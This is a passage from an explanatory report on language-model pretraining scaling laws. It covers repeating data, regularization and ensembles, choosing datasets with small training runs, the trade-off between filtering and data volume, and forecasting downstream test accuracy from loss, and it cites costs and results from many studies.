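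Chai and Xiong agree only in part. Under their fitted law, the best strategy for a fixed text is to raise model size and passes together until the loss stops improving, which happens at five or six passes for 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens. Within their grid, any further compute raises the loss, however the developer splits it between model size and passes.

### Stronger regularization and ensembles

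Techniques that discourage memorising are called regularization, and stronger regularization raises that limit. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0, the constant P fell by about 70%, but loss was higher at every compute budget when the text did not repeat. With 250 million unique tokens, their law predicts that the higher weight decay gives a lower loss above about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹, the strongly regularized model had a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the standard one.

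In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each model size. On 200 million tokens with the usual weight decay, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even when they tuned the number of passes over the data for each. With weight decay tuned to values as high as 3.2, about 30 times the standard, loss fell steadily as model size increased.

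They then added ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained models. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to unlimited size and unlimited members raises that multiple to 5.17. An ensemble multiplies the cost of serving, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight such models kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

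*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) adds another kind of regularization to strong weight decay, in which the model also practises predicting the next token when some earlier tokens are hidden at random. The improvement grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion, and the team estimates that it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The method needs a second forward pass for every batch, so it suits developers who are short of text but not compute.

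In the same runs, Xu and colleagues found that large models gained more from a larger dataset, which contradicts the three-term formula's assumption that extra text helps every model size equally. When training makes many passes over a fixed dataset, estimates from small models of how much new text would help the large one would therefore be too low.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most ambitious claims, which come from an October 2026 paper by Ethan Baron and colleagues. Baron and colleagues combine the three-term formula with an overfitting penalty of the form that Lovelace and colleagues proposed, and subtract a term for the gain from ensembles. They also fit rules for how weight decay should rise with model size and the number of passes. The rules gave results within 0.01 of the best loss at 16 times the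 compute of the runs used to fit them. With this recipe, loss on a fixed dataset keeps falling as compute grows, whereas with earlier recipes it rises.

Vegesna and colleagues extrapolate the law to a dataset of 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations of training compute, where it gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That much compute is 200 times what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and the dataset is 100,000 times the size of at least one of those behind the rules, which had only 50 million tokens. The four-constant penalty in the table above gave badly wrong predictions in a much shorter extrapolation.

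None of this changes the case for a second pass in the running example, which has 20 unique tokens per parameter. The five-model ensemble had 35 parameters per unique token, and matching that ratio on 1.4 trillion tokens would take 49 trillion parameters. Strong weight decay would probably hurt at two passes, since it raises the loss of models trained for only one or two.

The choice of weight decay matters more to a developer who plans many passes over a small dataset, such as one for a language with little written text. In small runs with weight decay fixed at 0.1, the loss will start to rise after a few passes, and the developer may conclude that more compute won't help. The runs by Kim and colleagues suggest that the rise comes largely from that weight decay setting. The developer therefore has to tune weight decay, like the learning rate, at each size and number of passes, and use the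 same rule to set it in the target run.

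## When the extra tokens come from a different dataset

A developer who has run out of the original text and would rather not repeat it must use different text for the extra tokens, such as a stricter selection of web pages, a licensed archive, or pages that a language model has rewritten. Small runs on other data have two uses.

A developer can use small training runs to choose between existing datasets by training the same small model on a sample of each and using the best-performing dataset in the target run. This works if the datasets rank the same way at the target run's size.

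Small runs can also help estimate the value of a dataset that nobody has collected yet. A developer considering paying for 1.4 trillion tokens of new text has none of it to train on, so they fit the curve to similar text and use it to estimate how much the new tokens would help. This works if the fitted constants carry over to the new text, especially the exponent β, which sets how quickly the benefit of extra tokens shrinks.

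### Why the losses do not compare

When two models are trained on different datasets, the developer can't just pick the one with the lower loss. If each model is tested on held-out text from its own dataset, a model trained on a dataset full of cookie notices and shop menus will have a lower loss than one trained on good essays, because its test text is easier to predict.

Testing every model on the same held-out text removes that problem but favours whichever dataset most resembles the test text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured loss on 21 kinds of held-out text, from patents to film subtitles. They fitted the three-term formula to models trained on 14 differently filtered versions of the web, then ranked the versions by each of its constants. The average correlations between rankings from different kinds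 of held-out text were only 0.32 to 0.46, where 1 would mean an identical order. For nine datasets that a language model had rewritten, they were 0.54 to 0.91.

The developer also cannot assume that models with equal losses have equal abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on this assumption in their own experiments, but they note that it holds only while the training data stays fixed, and they expect research on data to need different techniques from research on models. Most comparisons of datasets therefore use scores on downstream tasks, which test abilities such as answering questions or writing code.

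### How often small models pick the right dataset

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models to measure how well small runs can be used to choose between datasets. It covered 25 data recipes and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with 3 random seeds each. The recipes include well-known public collections of web text and variants of them, such as versions with the computer code removed, mixes of two collections in different proportions, and versions filtered to keep only the top tenth of pages. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 100 billion.

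The team gave each model its average score on ten multiple-choice tests. The target was the 1-billion-parameter models, and decision accuracy was the share of recipe pairs in which the recipe that scored higher at a smaller size also scored higher at the target size. The 25 recipes make 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Ranking the recipes by the scores of 150-million-parameter models got about 80% right.

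Each of those small models used about 2% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter target. At the prices used earlier, a small model costs about $40 and the target about $2,200. The real costs were probably several times higher, because the project took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, roughly eight times the number calculated from the operation count at 25% utilisation.

Some of the missing 20% was unattainable because repeated runs of the same recipe at the target size could have a standard deviation of two percentage points on most tests. Even after the team averaged three seeds, luck partly determined the winner of a close comparison.

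Magnusson and colleagues also tried to do better with scaling laws. They fitted a curve for each recipe across several model sizes, extended it to the target, and chose the recipe with the highest forecast score. The standard version has two steps:

L(C) = A/C^α + E, then score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first equation predicts the loss on the test from compute C, and the second converts that loss to a score along an S-shaped curve. The other letters are fitted constants. The team tried eight versions, and none picked the winner more often than a ranking at one size that used the same compute. Fitting the curves requires runs at several sizes, which take compute that could have gone to a single larger run.

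The better versions missed the target score by about 3 percentage points on average. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens missed by 65 points because all the models had nearly the same number of tokens per parameter.

An 80% success rate over pairs also doesn't mean an 80% chance of finding the best of 25 recipes, since the small runs would have to rank that recipe above 24 others. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is also short compared with the step to the running example, which has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest model in the suite. Nobody has measured decision accuracy across such a large difference in size.

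### Settings that change the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a rule based on model size, so every recipe at a given size trained with the same settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) argues that the developer wants the dataset that performs best with its own tuned settings. It varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and number of tokens per parameter, and found that the learning rate affected the ranking of datasets most. Even small changes to the learning rate could change which dataset looked better.

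The proposed explanation is that with a tiny learning rate, each update lowers the loss by about as much as would be predicted from how closely the training text matches the test text. At ordinary learning rates, the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes as the parameters change) also affects how much the loss changes, and this effect can outweigh that of the match.

Comparing datasets with small models is riskier than it looks, because good settings are rarest for small models. A developer who tests two datasets at a single learning rate may only learn which one suits that learning rate better. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset guards against this. At $40 a run, trying sixteen settings for each of two datasets costs about $1,300.

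### Which tests give reliable rankings

The ten tests differ greatly in how early they show which recipe will win. Scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were consistently informative with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, were almost uninformative until they came from the target models themselves, partway through training.

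Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain the differences with two measurements:

- Signal is the gap between the best and the worst model's score, divided by the average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by its average score.

For example, if 25 models score between 40% and 50% with an average of 45%, the signal is 0.22. If a typical model's score varies by 0.9 points between checkpoints, the noise is 0.02 and the ratio of signal to noise is 11. Across about ten tests, neither number alone was closely related to decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. With so few tests, the exact strength of the relation is uncertain. The developer can calculate the ratio from small runs alone, before knowing how any large model will perform.

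Changing how the developer scores the tests can raise the ratio. Accuracy counts only whether the model's top choice is right, so a small model that fails nearly every question gives no information. But the probability it assigns to the right answer still rises as it improves. Magnusson and colleagues found that with such likelihood scores, models using 0.01% of the target's compute (about enough to fully train a 10-million-parameter model) predicted more than 80% of the pairs correctly on several tests.

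Heineman and colleagues scored each test by bits per byte, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, divided by the answer's length. The table gives the decision accuracy of 150-million-parameter models for the 1-billion-parameter target.

| Test | Subject | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | School science | 93% | 93% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 89% | 92% |
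| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 73% | 73% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest ending | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 55% | 80% |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 74% | 96% |
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 46% | 77% |

The gains in the right-hand column come partly from a change of target. *Signal and Noise* calculates decision accuracy using the same measure for the small and large models, so in that column the small models predict the large models' likelihoods, not how many problems they solve. Magnusson and colleagues also used the small models' likelihood scores to predict how many problems the large models would solve. This raised decision accuracy on the two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but the two mathematics tests became predictable only when the target was also likelihood.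 In mathematics, small models are therefore good at predicting which dataset will make a larger model assign more probability to correct answers, but not which will make it solve more problems.

Raw likelihood also tended to become a worse guide than plain accuracy when runs were within a factor of ten of the target compute, so a developer who can afford runs that large should go back to using the score they care about.

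Developers can improve decision accuracy in two ways using data they already have. Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the average of 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratio raised decision accuracy by 2.6% over the full test. Many of the discarded subjects were also poor tests. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

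### Why choosing is easier than forecasting

Picking the better of two datasets only requires knowing which will lead to the higher score. Suppose models trained on two datasets will score 52% and 48% at the target size, and a scaling law predicts 55% and 51%. Each forecast is off by 3 points, nearly as much as the 4-point gap between the scores, but the ranking is still correct because the error is the same for both. When small runs do rank two datasets incorrectly, the final scores are also likely to be close, so the wrong choice lowers the score only slightly.

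The ranking is enough when both datasets cost the same. When the better one costs more, the developer also has to know whether the gap between them is worth the extra cost, and errors of 3 points can be as large as that gap.

Forecasting the gain in loss is harder still. With more text of the same kind, E and the size term cancel. When the extra tokens change the mixture, the fall in loss on some fixed held-out text is

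(E_old − E_new) + (A_old − A_new)/N^α + B_old/D^β − B_new/(2D)^β

even if both exponents stay the same. The floor no longer cancels, and it is the constant that small runs estimate worst. In the running example, doubling the tokens with similar text lowers the loss by 0.017 under the refitted constants, and the standard error of E in that refit is 0.03. If the developer estimates a separate floor for each dataset from separate small runs, the uncertainty in the difference will be larger than the whole gain from doubling.

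### Which constants the data changes

Ardalani and colleagues made their 23 datasets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained more than 100 models on each, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and 100 million to 200 billion tokens. They found that every constant in the formula changed with the dataset, including both exponents. Successive filters did not steadily improve the constants. Removing obscene pages raised α, removing garbled text lowered it, and removing duplicates raised it again.

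These changes would undermine the earlier advice on how to divide compute between tokens and parameters. At the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, the best model size varied across the datasets by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by up to 182.

Those numbers probably exaggerate the effect of the data. For five of the filtered datasets, the team's fits put E between 0.05 and 0.50, while the fits to Hoffmann's runs put it at 1.7 to 1.8. Text is too unpredictable for a model to approach a loss of 0.05, so the fits probably treat some irreducible loss as reducible, which makes β too low. Across the filtered datasets, B and β also had a correlation of 0.96, which suggests that the runs could not separate their effects.

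Shukor and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the exponents. Using their runs on mixtures of seven kinds of text, they compared laws that let different constants depend on the mixture:

- In the additive law, only the floor depends on the mixture. The value of extra tokens is then the same for every mixture, and one mixture is best at every size.
- In the joint law, A and B depend on the mixture too, so the best mixture can change with size.
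- In the full law, the exponents depend on it as well.

On models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, larger than any used for fitting, the average errors were 1.39%, 1.30% and 1.21%, so letting the exponents vary improved accuracy only slightly. The errors differed more between kinds of text than between laws. The additive law's error was 0.31% on one web collection and 4.45% on Wikipedia.

The choice of datasets may explain much of the disagreement. Shukor's team gave each of seven kinds of text a share of at least about 10%, so none could exceed about 40% and all the mixtures were fairly similar. The other study compared datasets that had been altered much more heavily, for example by having a language model rewrite every page. The safest reading is that exponents carry over between moderately different mixtures of the same sources, but can't be relied on after heavy filtering or rewriting.

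The additive law also passed a practical test. The team used it to find the mixture that would minimise the loss on a small, high-quality dataset, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of that mixture. The model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 30% for a model trained on equal shares of the sources and 25% for one trained on the collection's usual shares. The four models in the comparison were within two or three points of each other on most of the other tests. Ten to twenty mixtures were enough to fit the laws, but the laws assume that no source runs out.

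### Standing in for a dataset that does not exist yet

Given this evidence, the most defensible plan for a developer who has only similar text to experiment with is to borrow β from that text, buy a small sample of the new text, and use the sample to estimate B. If the joint law is right and B is 20% higher or lower for the new mixture than for the old one, the token term and the gain from further doubling also change by 20%. In the running example, the gain would be between 0.013 and 0.020 instead of 0.017, and lowering the loss by 0.001 would cost between about $90,000 and $134,000.

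An error in the exponent β does more harm. Ardalani and colleagues fitted β values from 0.16 to 0.23 for the five filtered datasets. Doubling the tokens removes 10% of the token term at the lower value and 15% at the higher, so borrowing β from the wrong dataset could change the forecast reduction by about 40% even if B is correct. Choshen's team also had mixed results with constants borrowed from other model families.

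The small runs should mix the sample with the old text in the same proportions as the target run. Training only on the new text would measure what a model learns from that text alone, but the developer wants to know what the new text adds to a model that has also trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of other text.

### Rankings that reverse with size

Ranking datasets at one model size doesn't show whether one overtakes another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues found that scaling curves often crossed, though they could not always tell a true crossing from noise. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) therefore recommends runs at a single size for quick comparisons and scaling laws to check that the ranking holds.

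Ardalani's team, for example, mixed ordinary web text with web pages that a language model had turned into questions and answers. The table uses the team's published constants to give the fitted law's loss at three scales, each with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Share of rewritten text | E | 1 billion parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 4.77 | 2.21 | 1.78 |
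| One third | 1.41 | 3.99 | 1.95 | 1.64 |
| Two thirds | 1.53 | 3.63 | 1.96 | 1.72 |
| All | 1.43 | 3.87 | 2.01 | 1.71 |

At 1 billion parameters the two-thirds mixture is clearly best. At 70 billion it ties with the one-third mixture, because the difference is smaller than the rounding in the published exponents. At 700 billion the one-third mixture is better because its floor is lower. The reversal depends on fitted floors, and 70 billion parameters is already nine times the size of the largest model the team trained, so the table illustrates how a reversal can arise but doesn't establish the model size at which it will happen.

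### Strict filtering against more text

A better-established reversal happens when the filtered text runs out. Strict filtering gives a small model better pages and leaves enough of them for its training. A large model needs more, so it has to train on the same pages repeatedly, and each further pass helps less.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They compared the whole sample with five filtered versions. Keeping only English pages left 28% of the tokens, the RefinedWeb recipe left 13%, and the strictest recipe, DCLM-Baseline, left 2%. They trained models of different sizes for many numbers of steps, tuned the weight decay, and measured the loss on three clean text collections.

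For models with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of ever beating the looser filters. For models with 330 million or more, it beat all five filters after enough passes, even though the test text was clean. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss of all when trained on the unfiltered text.

The team then enlarged the sample and compared it only with the RefinedWeb version. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text became the better choice after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, the filtered text stayed better throughout training on the largest sample. A developer who compared the datasets with a model of that size would choose the filtered text, however long the runs.

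Training on junk text seems to do large models little harm. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order, the small models did worse. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than it had without them, except when the shuffled text was eight times the size of the sample. In that case, the loss was still falling when the runs ended. They suggest that a large enough network can handle bad text in parts that don't interfere with the rest. This explanation fits a simple mathematical model that they analyse, but they did not look inside the trained networks.

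For the running example, filtering is still better. The team extrapolates that training on the whole of Common Crawl, about 240 trillion tokens, would outperform training on the RefinedWeb version only at around 10³⁰ operations, 1.7 million times the compute of the running example. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a budget of 2.8 trillion needs only a single pass. A run of 15.6 trillion, the length of Llama 3's, would need about four passes, so a looser filter would be worth testing.

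Other studies support a middle course. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that training once on all the unfiltered text beat repeating a strictly filtered part of it, but concluded that an intermediate filter with some repetition would probably beat both. By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that 350-million-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of German gave better answers when they saw strictly selected text several times than when they saw a random selection. The two results are compatible because strict filtering should work best for a small model that repeats its text only a few times.

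Ordinary scaling laws miss this reversal. *InfoLaw* (2026) varied both quality and repetition across datasets and found that the conventional relation between loss and compute held without repetition but broke down once the better text repeated. Matching the repetition in the small runs to that in the target run corrects for this, but Zhou and colleagues found that runs at more than one budget are needed when several sources are scarce. With two clean sources and one web collection, a 757-million-parameter model trained at a sixteenth of the target budget gave an estimated best share of 85% web text. Adding a second run at an eighth of the budget changed the estimate to 65%, which was the best share at the full budget.

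A developer choosing between two filters for the running example should therefore compare them at no fewer than two model sizes. Training a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, one on 140 billion tokens from each filter, costs about $36,000, and a 1-billion-parameter pair costs under $1,000. If the gap between the filters is smaller at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion, their ranking may not hold at 70 billion.

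### How much better data has been worth

The choice of dataset can matter far more than a doubling of tokens, measured in compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on the same ten tests that DataDecide used. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave the same score with 12.0 times less compute, and moving from the 2019 model design to the 2025 one gave it with 3.7 times less. Averaged over the six years, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year from data and 1.24 a year from model design. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

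A run of 10¹⁹ operations costs about $30 at the prices used earlier, and the running example uses nearly 60,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han give two reasons to expect better data to help less at that scale. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of text matters a great deal, while a large one has room for mediocre text and can learn from whatever is useful in it. Strict selection also forces a large model to repeat its text, especially when the developer trains it for many times the usual 20 tokens per parameter to make it cheaper to serve. Patel and Han did not test larger models, but the crossings that Mohri's team measured suggest the same trend.

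The size of the collection, by contrast, matters more as the token budget grows. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, so the running example would need more than 150 passes through it. Newer collections are far larger as well as cleaner. The 12-fold figure combines both advantages at a scale where the extra text hardly matters, so it is a poor estimate of either one at 1.4 trillion tokens.

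The comparison also understates the benefit of work on model design. As Patel and Han point out, much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, and an experiment with $30 runs can't measure that benefit.

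## Whether a lower loss means a more capable model

With the refitted constants, doubling the tokens of the 70-billion-parameter model lowers its loss by about 0.017. Customers see whether the model answers a question correctly or writes code that runs, not its loss. To put a price on a thousandth of loss, the developer must also forecast how much a lower loss will raise scores on downstream tasks.

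### From loss to accuracy in two steps

The usual method is the two-step one that Magnusson's team tried on datasets, in which one curve forecasts the loss on the test and a second turns that loss into accuracy. The first curve can be the three-term formula, fitted to the task loss (the bits per byte of the right answers) instead of the loss on general text. The second is the S-shaped curve from before:

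accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the difference between that and the top score, L₀ is the task loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k, which is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls, sets the steepness. The curve is S-shaped because a weak model guesses and a strong one can't score above 100%.

The value of extra tokens depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating task loss to score. Take a hypothetical four-choice test with b = 25%, a = 75%, L₀ = 0.9 and k = −8. Lowering the task loss by 0.05, from 1.40 to 1.35, raises the score from 26% to 27%. The same reduction from 0.925 to 0.875 raises it from 59% to 66%. Going from 0.45 to 0.40 again raises it by less than one point.

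### How well the two steps predict

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of this method. It used a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the scores of two much larger ones, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder had one model for each combination of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four training lengths, 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% of the total for the two larger models, and would cost about $16,000 at the prices used earlier.

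The team fitted the first curve to the final task losses of the 16 runs, separately for each test. They fitted the second curve to about 1,400 points, because they also used checkpoints from throughout training. They added one invented point, a loss of zero with an accuracy of 100%, to keep the curve sensible on tests that the small models had barely started to pass.

The table gives the forecast and measured accuracy in percent. The last two columns subtract the 7-billion score from the 13-billion one.

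| Test | 7B forecast | 7B measured | 13B forecast | 13B measured | Forecast gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
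| ARC Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The accuracy forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The errors were about 2 points or less on the first four tests and averaged 6.9 on the other four. They were largest on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions, because both steps made the forecast too low. The first step predicted too high a task loss, and the second gave too low an accuracy for any given loss.

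A close fit to the small runs did not guarantee accurate predictions for the targets. The three-term formula matched the ladder's task losses to within about 1% on every test, but its predictions of the targets' task losses were off by 5% to 7% on average.

For a developer deciding whether to spend more, the gain in score matters more than the score itself, and the ladder forecast gains more accurately. Averaged over the eight tests, it predicted a gain of 1.5 points from the smaller target to the larger, and the measured gain was 1.6. Some of that agreement is luck, because the gain on ARC Easy was four times the forecast and the OpenBookQA score fell. But OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a model that gets half of them right a standard error of about 2 points.

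The larger target used 2.4 times the compute of the smaller one and cost about $0.7 million more, or roughly $460,000 per point. The running example starts from about 1.5 times the compute of the larger target. If returns are similar there, doubling its tokens would add about one point to scores like these. This estimate is crude because most of the extra compute in the ladder study went into parameters, but it is probably the right order of magnitude.

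Bhagia's team also left out two tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models' scores on them didn't improve steadily. The errors in the table therefore come only from tests whose scores already looked predictable at small sizes.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Forecasting a model's scores from its loss assumes that models with the same loss will get the same scores, however they were trained. Under this assumption, a smaller model trained on more tokens should do as well as a larger model trained on fewer if both reach the same loss.

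There is decent evidence that a lower loss means a more capable model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which models with the same pretraining loss tended to get the same scores, even when they differed in parameters or tokens. (Pretraining is the next-token training described so far, not any training that follows it.) If this holds, a developer can use loss alone to compare buying more tokens with buying more parameters. The running example is a favourable case for relying on loss, since the second 1.4 trillion tokens resemble the first and nothing else about the model changes.

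The assumption that a lower loss means a more capable model is much weaker across models from different developers, partly because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If one model cuts a page into 30% more tokens than another and both give the whole page the same probability, its loss per token is 23% lower. Measuring loss per byte removes this difference, but using another developer's curve of accuracy against loss per token would carry it over.

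High loss doesn't prove low ability either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur, yet it could be extremely capable. Nobody would build that model by accident, but a change in training can still affect the loss and the useful abilities by quite different amounts, because loss counts every token of the held-out text, including many that have nothing to do with what customers want.

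### Tests that do not follow the loss

The 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho is mostly about how often the link breaks. They went back to the 46 downstream tests that Gadre and colleagues had used and plotted each score against the loss. In the best case the points fall on a simple curve,

score = a × e^(cL) + b,

which becomes a straight line once the loss is exponentiated. Only 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, behaved that way. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered too widely to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

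That 39% counts only the tests that meet the straight-line criterion, not every ability that can be forecast. A test on which scores stay flat and then jump fails this criterion, but an S-shaped curve may fit it quite well once some of the small models' scores have started to rise. Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments. Gadre's team and Magnusson's team had ten tests in common and found different trends on three of them. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but improved smoothly in Magnusson's, perhaps because Gadre's team used fewer answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer can avoid both problems by training small models across a wide range of losses and using the same version of each test at every size.

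Abilities that appear only above a certain model size are harder to predict from small runs. Bhagia's team give an example from multiple-choice tests. When the model assigns a probability to each full answer and the likeliest is taken as its choice, scores improve steadily across a wide range of sizes. The same questions can also be posed by listing all the choices and asking for a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. Every model in the 16-run ladder would have scored at chance on this second format, so the team could not have used those scores to predict when the ability would appear.

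The S-curve doesn't solve this, because scores on its flat part give almost no information about its steep part. If the small runs reach task losses of 1.40 and 1.35 on the earlier hypothetical test, the original curve predicts scores of 26.3% and 27.0%. A second curve, with L₀ = 0.4 and k = −4, predicts 26.3% and 26.6%. No test of ordinary length could distinguish the two curves from these runs, but at a task loss of 0.9, the first predicts 62% and the second 34%.

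Even people with far more data than a few small runs provide have not predicted which capabilities a lower loss will bring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new "transformative capabilities" when the company's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on its own held-out text, but he doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

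### Why accuracy is harder to forecast than likelihood

Even without a threshold, accuracy is a rougher guide than the loss it comes from. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains this by tracing how a multiple-choice score is computed. The model first gives the correct answer a probability. Dividing that by the total probability of all the listed answers gives the correct answer's share. Accuracy is then 1 if the correct answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

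Suppose a question has four choices. A small model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right answer, 0.03 to the most tempting wrong answer, and 0.005 to each of the other two. A larger model assigns 0.04 to the right answer, 0.05 to the most tempting wrong answer, and again 0.005 to each of the other two. The probability of the right answer has doubled, so its loss has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2. But its share of the four choices' total probability has risen only from 33% to 40%, and both models get the question wrong. To forecast accuracy, the developer also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, which the scaling law for the loss doesn't predict.

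One study measured how closely scores on individual ARC Challenge questions tracked training compute in five families of models. The log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to all the choices, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and for accuracy the fraction was lower still. The Brier score, a smoother measure that adds up the squared errors in the shares, didn't help, because the correlation weakens once the wrong answers enter the calculation.

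These correlations are for single questions, but a test score averages the results of hundreds or thousands of questions. Averaging removes much of the noise, so scores on whole tests can still follow a curve. This is also why Gadre's team found clearer trends in averages over many tests than in any one test.

### Forecasting the score directly

If chaining two curves compounds the errors, a developer could try one. In a study from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, drop the loss altogether and fit

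−ln(Q) = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at 20. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale Q so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives an S-shape with only two constants. If α were 0.2, for instance, each doubling of compute would multiply −ln(Q) by 0.87. A score of 5% would rise to 7.4%, a score of 50% to 54.7%, and a score of 90% to 91.2%.

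The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the law to the runs that used less compute, and forecast runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The forecasts missed by 2.0 points on average across twelve tests, with errors ranging from half a point on SciQ, another set of science questions, to 5.6 points on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. A more flexible formula with a bend missed by 2.5 points on average, though each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve tests. The direct law extrapolated better than the two-step method when the team tried that method on its own data.

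Apple's errors are about half of Bhagia's, but Bhagia extrapolated much further, to targets that took about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest run in the ladder. On ARC Challenge, Apple's forecast was off by 0.7 points and Bhagia's by more than 10, and the longer extrapolation probably explains most of that gap. In the running example, forecasting the doubled run from a run no more than 6.7 times smaller would require a run costing about $540,000, far more than the $150,000 the information was worth in the hypothetical decision.

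For the direct law, the team also used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the law can't forecast an ability that none of the small runs has begun to show.

Apple's version for changing ratios is closer to the developer's question:

−ln(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β

The accuracy formula resembles the three-term formula without the floor, because the team assumes that unlimited compute would bring accuracy to 100%. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included all those at the highest ratio of 160 tokens per parameter. That is larger than the one point or so that doubling the tokens might add.

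### Counting success over many attempts

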